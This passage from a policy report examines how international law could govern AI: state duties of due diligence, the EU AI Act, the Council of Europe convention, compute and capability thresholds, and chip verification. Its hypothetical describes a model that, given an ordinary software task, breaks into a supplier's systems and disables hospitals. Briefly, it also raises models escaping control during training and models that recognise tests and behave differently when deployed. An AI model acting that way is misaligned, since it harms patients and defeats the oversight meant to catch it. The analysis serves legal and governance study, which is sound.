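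These treaties are harder to apply to harm abroad. The Human Rights Committee says states should regulate companies on their territory whose activities directly affect life elsewhere in reasonably foreseeable ways. The European Court takes a narrower view. In 2024 it refused to hear a climate case brought by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction.

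Druzin and colleagues combine the right to life with precaution, and conclude that states must act against existential risk from AI before anyone can measure it. Their reading extends "reasonably foreseeable" well beyond the human rights cases above, which concerned hazards that experts already understood. The right to life has one advantage over the duty between states, which is that victims may claim a remedy themselves, including compensation, but they still need a body that will hear them. The United States has not accepted the Committee's power to consider individual complaints, and China has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

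### Reviewing weapons before they exist

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies the earliest of these requirements. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when the state studies the weapon, and nobody has to show a risk first. It can therefore cover a weapon that does not yet exist, provided the state has a definite enough idea of it to study.

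The standard of care is much less clear. Article 36 prescribes no method of review, and it does not oblige a state to publish the result or let anyone check it. Reviewers can test a few conventional missiles and expect the rest to behave the same way. But an AI system may behave differently after an update or in unfamiliar surroundings, and the article does not specify when such a change makes a weapon "new" again.

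Article 36 does not cover a general-purpose model built for civilians until a state considers using it as a weapon or in a method of warfare. States could also dispute whether it covers a program that only recommends targets. Other law covers some of what Article 36 leaves out. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, applies sovereignty, non-intervention and due diligence to the development of military AI as well as its use.

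A state that is party to the protocol, which the United States is not, breaches it by skipping the review. Other states will rarely find out, so in practice a claim for reparation is likely to arise only after someone uses the weapon unlawfully. The humanitarian journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) asks which state is accountable, for what and to whom, when an AI application has selected the target and civilians die. Boutin finds in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that scholars have relatively neglected state responsibility for military AI.

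### A model that disables hospitals

Suppose a company in state A trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. A customer gives the model an ordinary software task. To finish it, the model breaks into a supplier's systems and makes changes that disable hospital computers in state B. Patients die, although nobody in either country intended harm.

State A is not responsible for the company's conduct itself. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, explains that international law attributes to a state the acts of those who exercise governmental authority, even when they exceed their instructions. If A's own army had been running the model, the model's actions would count as A's, including any that went beyond what the army wanted. Because a private company was running it, B has to base its claim on A's failure to regulate the company. The International Court of Justice took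 this approach to private greenhouse gas emitters, and Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal blog, proposes it as an alternative to attributing an AI system's conduct directly to a state. The Swiss government set a precedent after chemicals from a Sandoz plant polluted the Rhine in 1986, when it acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry with due diligence.

If there were no warning signs, B's claim would probably fail on foreseeability. B could argue that A should have looked for the danger, but B would have to show that the tests a careful government requires would have found it. If the best available tests would have revealed nothing, A has not breached the duty, even if A did very little. This defence is already hard to use for hacking in general, because researchers have published so much about what models can do. It would be more convincing for an ability nobody had thought to test.

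Once the hospitals begin to fail, A knows of the danger and must notify B and use its powers over the company to stop the model. If A stayed silent for a week, B would have a claim like the one in *Corfu Channel* for the damage done in that week.

The law of state responsibility provides no remedy for the earlier damage. A United Nations note on the International Law Commission's work distinguishes losses like these, which occur even though everyone took due care, from the consequences of wrongful acts. In 2006 the Commission drafted principles on how to share such losses, but the General Assembly only took note of the text. B's hospitals would have to sue the company in a national court. Some treaties make it easier for victims to get compensation. Chesterman cites the 1972 Space Liability Convention, under which a launching state must pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground,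 without proof of fault.

Foreseeability would be fairly easy to show if, six months before the failure, an independent laboratory had published tests in which the model broke into simulated hospital networks without being told to. The tests would have revealed a risk of this kind of harm, even if they did not predict which hospitals would fail or when, and any officials in A who had not read them should have.

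The dispute would shift to what A did in those six months. If it made the company restrict the model, checked that the company had complied and warned B, it may have met the standard even though the hospitals failed. If it did nothing, it breached its duty, and it could not excuse itself by saying that its laws gave it no power over the company. Britain tried a similar argument in the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, after a private British shipyard had built a warship that raided US merchant ships for the Confederacy. The tribunal objected that Britain had overlooked its obligation to amend insufficient laws. If A asked the company for an explanation and accepted it, judges could reasonably disagree about whether that was enough.

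To win compensation, B would also have to prove a sufficiently direct and certain link between A's breach and the damage. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, whether the harm would have occurred but for the conduct, from legal causation, whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Because A's wrongful conduct is a failure to act, B must show that proper regulation would have kept the hospitals running, which is harder than showing that the model shut them down. A would point to the customer's instructions and to any outdated software in the hospitals. These contributing causes would not excuse A but might reduce the compensation it owes. If a criminal had directed the attack, legal causation would be even harder to prove, though the published tests would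 make that misuse foreseeable too.

Most of the evidence would be on the company's computers in A. *Corfu Channel* helps B, because the Court allowed a victim state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state controls the place where the proof lies. The Commission would also put more of the burden on A to show that it had complied. But *Trail Smelter* required clear and convincing evidence, which would make B's case harder. If someone had copied the model and run it on rented machines in several countries, B might not know which state to accuse. Chesterman therefore suggests an international red line requiring that the conduct of AI systems remain traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one state.

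If B proved all this, A would owe full reparation, and a court unsure of the exact loss could award a lump sum. But the International Court of Justice could hear the case only if A had consented to its jurisdiction.

### Whether existing law is enough

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, an article from the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that policymakers should not overlook existing law, whose rules were negotiated over decades and are not tied to any particular technology. Coco and Dias (2023), in *Handle with Care*, likewise treat due diligence as a way to manage the risks of AI. Chesterman thinks that existing human rights norms and product liability laws can deal with bias and ordinary safety problems. The United States takes a similar position in the talks on autonomous weapons. A general duty such as due diligence also suits a fast-moving technology, because the care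 it requires rises as tests reveal more, without states having to renegotiate.

The same flexibility makes the law vague. The International Law Commission considered listing dangerous activities in its articles but decided against it, partly because new technology would soon make the list out of date. The articles leave states to interpret the word "significant". No existing rule sets the score on a hacking test at which a model counts as dangerous, or the number of tests a government must require. New treaty duties could set such thresholds, but under present law A and B may each believe in good faith that the law supports its position.

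In practice, existing law also works mostly after harm has occurred. A is in breach as soon as it unreasonably ignores the tests, and B could demand action immediately if it knew about them, but it often would not know because companies keep much of the evidence to themselves. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that the response after harm is weak too. Work on responsible AI has concentrated on prevention and left compensation and liability underdeveloped, especially across borders.

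These duties are also hard to enforce. The Just Security article concedes that no central body enforces them and that political divisions often paralyse the UN Security Council. Albania contested the compensation that the Court awarded in *Corfu Channel* in 1949 and settled with Britain only in 1992. *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Figueroa, 2025) adds that international law places the burden on states, whose ability to regulate is very unequal, and that some technology companies have more resources than the countries where they operate.

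The case for relying on existing law is fairly strong for most present uses of AI but weaker for the most capable models. Governments that host these models already have good legal grounds to look for dangers and act on what they find, without a new treaty. But a government that will restrain its own companies only if its rivals do the same needs to know what counts as compliance, and the duty of due diligence does not define this. Chesterman considers the lack of red lines on uncontrollable AI the main gap in global governance. Reparation is of little use there, because it can partly make good the damage to a hospital network but not the extinction that Druzin and colleagues want states to prevent.

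## Rules on how AI is used

Rules on how AI is used can be more definite than the duty of due diligence, which does not specify how much care a government must take. Their drafters can decide in advance what the suppliers and users of a system, such as one for screening job applicants, owe to the people it affects. Two leading examples come from Europe. The European Union's AI Act applies directly to companies and public bodies. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. *Regulating AI from Europe* (Presno Linera and Meuwese, 2025) compares the two texts, which negotiators finished at almost the same time in summer 2024.

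### From a named use to a remedy

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who qualifies for housing benefit. Lawmakers who want to regulate this use have to define it, judge how much harm it could do, impose duties in proportion to that harm, and give people who are harmed a way to complain. The risk tiers in the EU's AI Act cover the first three steps.

| Tier | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
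| Prohibited | Social scoring | Nobody may sell or use the system for this |
| High risk | Deciding who receives welfare benefits | Suppliers and users must meet detailed safety duties |
| Transparency | Chatbots and deepfakes | People must learn that AI is involved |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost no new duties |

Defining a use of AI precisely is difficult. The Act bans social scoring but permits credit scoring as a high-risk use, so it must distinguish the two. The ban covers scoring people on their behaviour or traits when the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did.

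The city's system falls in the high-risk tier. The supplier must manage the system's risks, train it on data of adequate quality, keep technical records and build it so that a person can oversee and override it. The city must assign someone competent to oversee the system, and must assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Rejected claimants can ask what part the system played in the decision and can complain to a regulator.

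The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing them. The new dates would be December 2027 at the latest for uses like the city's and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A main reason was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready, though the Commission had first proposed the Act in 2021. Lawmakers can take years to turn a general duty into something an engineer can check, even when they understand a use and its dangers fairly well.

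### The late addition of general-purpose AI

The 2021 draft assigned each AI system to a tier based on its intended purpose. General-purpose AI has no single intended purpose. The developer of a language model cannot say which tier it belongs to, because one customer may use it to write poems and another to rank job applicants.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the gap obvious. The Act was still under negotiation, so lawmakers could add separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which apply regardless of how customers use the models. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the version the European Parliament adopted in March 2024 covered powerful systems like ChatGPT. Developers must document their models and inform the companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also test for severe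 risks and reduce them. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of computation belongs to this group.

There is a practical argument for adding duties on developers to rules on uses. If 500 companies build the same model into their hiring software, a rule on uses makes each company responsible for finding the same flaw, but only the developer can examine how the model was made or retrain it. If the developer also had a duty to fix the flaw, it could do so once for all 500 companies.

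The EU was also lucky that ChatGPT arrived before its AI law was finished. If it had arrived two years later, lawmakers would have had to amend a finished law. Amending a treaty would be even harder, because a change normally binds only the parties that accept it.

### What the convention covers

The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature took two years to negotiate, according to TRT World, and involved the Council's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican. It applies to activities in the "lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions. That definition is broad enough to cover a city's benefits software, a chatbot and probably most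 future AI.

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements and national law. It has no risk tiers or list of banned uses, and the Council's *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. In practice the convention works mostly as a rule on uses rather than models, even though the "lifecycle" it covers includes design and development. This is because it largely exempts research and directs governments to judge risk by a system's context and intended use.

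Governments and companies have different obligations under the convention. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf, such as a contractor running a city's benefits system. For other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, but it may choose how. It files a declaration that it will either apply the convention's main principles and duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can amend that declaration at any time.

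Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, includes three parties' declarations on how they will address AI use by companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies. The EU will do so through the AI Act, so postponing the Act's high-risk duties would also postpone much of what the EU has promised under the treaty. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it did not specify.

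The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* calls this arrangement a "get-out clause" for the private sector. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, likewise expects the exemption of most private-sector activities to limit the convention's effectiveness. "Exemption" is a little too strong, because a party that did nothing about companies would breach the convention. But other parties would struggle to prove that a weak measure was not "appropriate". The choice matters most for the United States, where several leading developers are based. The Dutch database shows no declaration from the United States.

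### Security, defence and research

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence.

Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that the security exception weakens the convention. His example, reported in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*, was Israel's use of AI to select and attack targets in Gaza. Israel has signed the convention, but the exclusion for defence would probably cover that use even without the security exception. The security exception may matter more for domestic surveillance. A government that justified a surveillance system on security grounds would still have to respect the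 right to privacy, but it could avoid the convention's own duties to document the system and hear complaints about it.

The exception for research and development covers AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless developers test them in ways that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention therefore would not apply to a company that tested a hiring model on invented applicants, but it might if the applicants were real.

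### Article 16 and the people affected

The main duties on risk are in Article 16. Each party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must be graduated, so that more dangerous systems receive more attention, and must:

- take account of the intended use and of how severe and how probable the harm is
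- consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake
- apply repeatedly during the system's life, with monitoring and written records
- require testing, where appropriate, before first use and after significant changes

For the city's benefits system, this could mean testing it on old claims before launch, checking whether it refuses some groups unfairly, and testing it again when the supplier replaces the underlying model. Retesting is valuable because the technology changes through updates. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets each government decide whether to test, and Article 16 doesn't specify what results a system must achieve to pass.

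Article 16 also contains the convention's nearest equivalent to the AI Act's bans. Each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses where it considers them incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party must consider a ban but does not have to adopt one, and this duty applies only once its government decides that a use is incompatible with those values. A government that practised social scoring and considered it compatible with them would not have to assess a ban, whereas the AI Act bans social scoring regardless of a member state's view.

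The convention's remedies are more concrete. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, parties must ensure that it is documented and that authorised bodies can see the records. Affected people must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, where appropriate, and to complain to a competent authority. The convention limits these duties to remedies that a state's other international obligations already require and that fit its domestic legal system. A claimant in the city would therefore have better evidence for the kinds of appeal that already exist, but the convention probably wouldn't create new ones.

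Each party must also set up independent domestic oversight and report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. No international court enforces the convention. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose.

### Signed but not in force

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe counts 21 signatories, but in September 2026 only the EU had ratified the convention. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) dates that ratification to 15 May 2026, and the Council's entries for November 2026 include no others. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so if that ratification had arrived on 10 December 2026, the convention would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

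The Council's publicity says the 21 signatories include all G7 members. That is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, since Overheid.nl lists no EU member state separately. The EU has 27 members but counts as one signatory, and it is not a member state of the Council. So unless EU countries also sign individually, the three ratifications required from member states must come from a group of 15 that includes Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Canada, Japan or the United States could supply only the one remaining ratification.

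Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer in Washington, calls the convention "expressive hard law", Portfolio reports. It is hard law because it is a treaty rather than a recommendation or an ethical code, but its institutions have not started work, so for now it mainly signals what governments support. A state that signs gains the reputation of backing the first binding AI treaty without having to change its laws at once.

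Jimoh offers several explanations for the delay, starting with domestic approval. North Macedonia signed in May 2026 and still had to analyse the convention and align its law with it, as Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reports. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties because it could gradually build shared expectations about what the convention's vague duties require. They may be especially wary if competitors have not accepted the same duties. The EU had less to fear because it had already passed the AI Act. Its Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

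Jimoh's label fits the period before entry into force well. It would remain partly accurate afterwards, since governments would still choose their own measures and no court could overrule them. But they would have to report on those measures to one another, which they do not have to do today.

Signing a treaty has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty on how treaties work, a signatory has a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty lasts until the state ratifies the treaty or makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, as the United States did in 2002 when it wrote to the UN that it would not join the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. For a party that has ratified, as the EU has, the same duty continues until the treaty takes effect, provided that this is not "unduly delayed",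 a term Article 18 does not define. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, and the EU is not a party to it, but lawyers generally regard the core of Article 18 as customary law.

Article 18 forbids very little in this case. A signatory that does nothing about AI does not defeat the convention's purpose, and it does not yet have to assess risks or hear complaints. A law abolishing every remedy against decisions made with AI might come close to defeating that purpose, but the state could repeal it before ratifying. The obligation has more force when an act cannot be undone, as when a state destroys an object it has agreed to hand over.

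### Where rules on uses work well

Rules on how AI is used suit harms that people already understand and that have identifiable victims. A person who loses housing benefit can point to the decision, its date and the authority that made it. The hospitals in state B, by contrast, had to trace their losses through a private company to a foreign government's failure to regulate it.

Rules on use can also outlast the technology. A ban on social scoring applies to both a simple statistical model and next year's frontier model, so regulators do not have to keep revising a threshold as models improve. The ban also leaves developers free to improve the same model for medicine or translation.

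However, victims can use these rules only if they know that AI was involved. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a hiring system ranked them last. Under the convention, governments must seek to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, but an applicant may never interact with the system that ranks them. The convention's separate duty to inform affected people applies only where "appropriate and applicable". Some harms, such as a slow loss of public trust in elections, have no particular victim, so they are harder to turn into complaints.

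The AI Act sets clearer duties than the convention. It specifies which documents a supplier must keep, whereas Article 16 of the convention leaves each government to work out what "appropriate" testing means, much as governments already do under due diligence.

### Uses nobody listed, malfunctions and harm before release

A list of uses covers only what its drafters thought of. The Commission can add some high-risk uses to the AI Act without a new law, but only in fields that the Act already names, such as employment and policing. The convention avoids this problem by covering any use that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That breadth makes it vague, so two governments can reach opposite conclusions about the same new use. Hoxtell regards the convention's flexible, technology-neutral principles as a strength, and they probably are for a treaty that has to last,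 but they are less helpful to a government that wants its rivals to accept the same limits.

Baker objects that rules on uses miss malfunctions in permitted uses. This objection is strongest against simple bans. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to test them for accuracy and robustness, which addresses malfunctions, and the convention's duties to test and monitor could do the same. Baker also accepts that states could limit how far operators build AI into critical infrastructure. But the duties in the Act and the convention depend on a system's intended use, and a general-purpose model can do things unrelated to that use. The city would test whether its software judges claims fairly. It would have little reason to test whether the underlying model can break into other computers, and few cities would have the staff to do so.

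Rules on uses have the most difficulty with harm that occurs before a model is released. Thieves could steal a model's weights before anyone has sold access to it, or a model could escape its developers' control during training. In either case, there may not yet be a user for the rules to bind. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, has said that laws on AI must also address "the evolutions of AI still to come". The convention's broad definition does this for future systems that reach the public, but mostly not for those still in the laboratory. The main exception is a duty to exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks, including those that arise in research. If a government learned that a laboratory on its territory had trained a dangerous model, it might have to tell the other parties. But the convention would not oblige it to stop the work as long as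 the laboratory's tests threatened nobody's rights.

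## Rules on models, capabilities and computing power

Rules on models, unlike rules on uses, can apply well before release. A duty to guard the weights, test the model or warn other governments about it can bind a developer that is still training the model.

Because these duties cannot depend on a model's purpose, lawmakers and companies use thresholds to exempt small, harmless projects. They base the thresholds on how much computation went into training the model, what the model can do in tests, or how much its developer earns.

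### Counting training computation

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain how to estimate the total before training starts. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. That gives:

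training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The same model would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on enough additional text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training computation | EU presumption |
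|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Does not apply |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP | Applies |
| 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Applies |

The formula is rough but works well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a real model of the largest size in the table, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. This gap of about 6% matters only for a model very close to the threshold.

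Regulators can also check a developer's figure against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed that the chips achieved. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations a second. Training usually achieves 20 to 60% of top speed, and at 40% the run would have taken about 67 days. If Meta had reported a run of two weeks, at least one of its figures would have been wrong, because the chips could not have finished that quickly even at top speed. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates so that regulators can compare them.

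Deciding which computation counts is harder. Erben and colleagues would leave out failed experiments because these do not change the final model. If a developer combined ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, because joining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They admit that a developer could exploit this by hiding computation in many slightly smaller models.

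### What happens above the EU's line

A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer may then argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Releasing the model under an open-source licence does not remove these duties. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

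The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some about security and independent testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, its AI Office can test a model itself. A treaty body would have these powers only if states gave them to it.

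### Why a fixed line ages

Erben and colleagues report that the computation used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest training runs grow between 64-fold and 125-fold in three years, so a threshold set near the frontier soon covers models that are no longer among the most advanced. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU's threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Erben and colleagues had already recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

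Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed computing threshold can miss dangerous models even when it covers too many models overall. According to an official comment quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons in 2025, many models were probably above the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier abilities with less computation.

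A threshold based on training computation also does not count the computation a model uses after training. A model can answer a question at once, or it can reason at length, try many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. The first model would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the second below it, though both could do the same thing. According to *Beyond Training*, no existing threshold regime attaches duties to this later computation.

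*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and running computation. That would track ability better, but customers can decide how long a model works on a task, so a regulator would not know the total before release. A treaty could cap running computation instead, but someone would have to monitor every copy of the model.

Developers can also use distillation, in which they train a small model on a large one's outputs. The small model gains much of the large one's ability without repeating its training. If a model with 405 billion parameters wrote all 15 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, it would use about two operations per parameter for each token, or roughly 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If counted, that would push the small model over the threshold. Erben and colleagues would not count it, because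 developers can reuse the text for other models and auditors would struggle to trace its origin. But they note that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model before release.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, raises a similar problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts typical fine-tuning at less than 1% of that computation. Almost everyone who fine-tunes a model will therefore stay far below the limit, even if they teach it something dangerous.

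### How fast abilities become cheap

The price of using a given AI capability is falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a particular test score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents a question.

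Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, says that costs fall by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score, but by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, costs would fall 75-fold at the first rate and less than five-fold at the second. Prices therefore drop fastest just after an ability appears, when governments are probably still discussing how to respond.

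Epoch AI's figure measures the cost of running models on five tests of mathematics, science and games, not training efficiency, so the EU cannot use it to decide how far to move its threshold. Developers may also have trained some models specifically for such tests. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the underlying rate of price decline at about 47% a quarter. Even if the true rate were half that, many more companies could soon afford an ability that only a few can afford today. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. A rule that covers only the largest developers may therefore control access to a new ability for only about a year before people can run a similar model at home.

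Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the most advanced models, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

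Regulators would first have to decide whether a computing-power threshold is meant to track the newest and largest models or to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability. The first purpose would mean raising the threshold as training runs grow, and the second would mean lowering it as training becomes more efficient, so a single threshold cannot serve both for long.

### Thresholds based on what a model can do

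A capability threshold avoids these problems by measuring ability directly. It needs a description of the ability, a test with a pass mark, and a duty that begins when a model passes. For example, a treaty might require a developer to tighten security, and its home government to warn the other parties, once a model can break into well-defended networks without human help.

Companies already use thresholds of this kind in their own policies. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards against theft and misuse on its model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make biological, chemical or similar weapons. Treaty drafters would also have to choose whether a duty begins when tests prove an ability or when nobody can rule it out. The second option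 gives developers a reason to test well, whereas under the first they gain by testing badly.

Drafters would also have to specify the test conditions. If a model breaks into a practice network in 20% of its attempts, it will usually fail when given one attempt, but over ten independent attempts it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once. Whether it "can" break in therefore depends on how many attempts the testers allow and on the time, money and software tools they give it. A hostile state would provide all of these generously, so testers should do the same if the test is meant to detect danger.

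It also matters who tests a model. Developers know their models best, but they lose sales if a model fails a test. Under the AI Act, developers do most of the testing, and the AI Office can repeat the tests. States could also give the job to an international institution. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for a body to monitor AI safety. The body might also convene states when a model crosses a threshold.

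A test can show that a model has an ability, but even a good tester can miss one. The tester may use the wrong instructions, or a customer may later fine-tune the model or connect it to better tools. The UN's scientific panel warned that some models can recognise tests, and such a model might refuse to write an attack program in the laboratory but write it for a customer. A treaty should therefore not treat passing a test as a permanent licence.

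Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, conclude that computation is a better trigger for regulation than tests for dangerous abilities. Such tests cover dangers that somebody has thought of, whereas a computation threshold applies to a large model even if nobody knows what might go wrong with it. The researchers would use broad capability tests to keep the threshold current, and an expert panel would lower it when a new model matched an older one with less computation. They accept that testing is still imprecise and would leave a wide safety margin.

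This is a good reason to use computation to decide which models need testing, but not to rely on it alone. A model distilled from a larger one could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold, as could one that reasons for a long time. The EU presumes that models above its threshold are covered and can also designate smaller ones, which seems better than using either threshold by itself.

### Can drafters define an ability in advance?

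Reinforcement learning shows why Maas prefers regulating capabilities to banning techniques. Developers use it to make models better at both mathematics and hacking, so a ban would stop both uses. Developers might also reach the same hacking ability by another method that the ban did not cover. A capability threshold would apply to a dangerous ability whichever method produced it. Rayón-Viña summarises a related lesson from Maas's book, that regulation fails when it focuses on the artefact.

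The main objection is that drafters have to describe an ability before anyone has seen it. Chesterman notes that red lines have historically been more effective than bans on techniques, but that specifying the harm is a problem. He cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984 as an example of lawmakers defining a new danger too broadly. Read literally, it allowed people to be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse.

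The objection is strong against any attempt to list all the dangerous abilities of future AI. It is weaker for abilities that people already have, such as breaking into networks or making a pathogen more infectious, because experts can describe what success looks like even if no model has achieved it. "Superhuman persuasion" is much harder to define, since there is no agreement on how much persuasion is unacceptable. States could start with rules on the abilities they can describe, and use a computation threshold to monitor large models whose abilities they cannot predict.

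### Thresholds based on the developer

A law can also base its rules on the size of the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses both training compute and revenue. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it puts its heaviest duties on those that, together with their affiliates, also had annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller covered developers must still publish basic information about a model and report critical safety incidents.

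| Threshold | When the developer knows it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Before training | Efficient models can stay below it |
| Capability | After testing | Tests can miss an ability |
| Revenue | When it closes last year's accounts | Says little about the model |

A revenue threshold is easy for a government to check and spares start-ups paperwork they cannot afford, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory may train a very capable model years before it has many customers. The threshold would work even less well in a treaty, because military laboratories have no revenue and rival governments may fear their models most. Revenue could still be useful for deciding which companies pay for inspections.

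### What states could verify

States that accept a limit on models will want evidence that others are keeping to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) both begin with chips, since developers need thousands of them to train a large model.

Inspectors could start with simple methods, such as visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that no one removes any. Future chips could report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply, which would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. But each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

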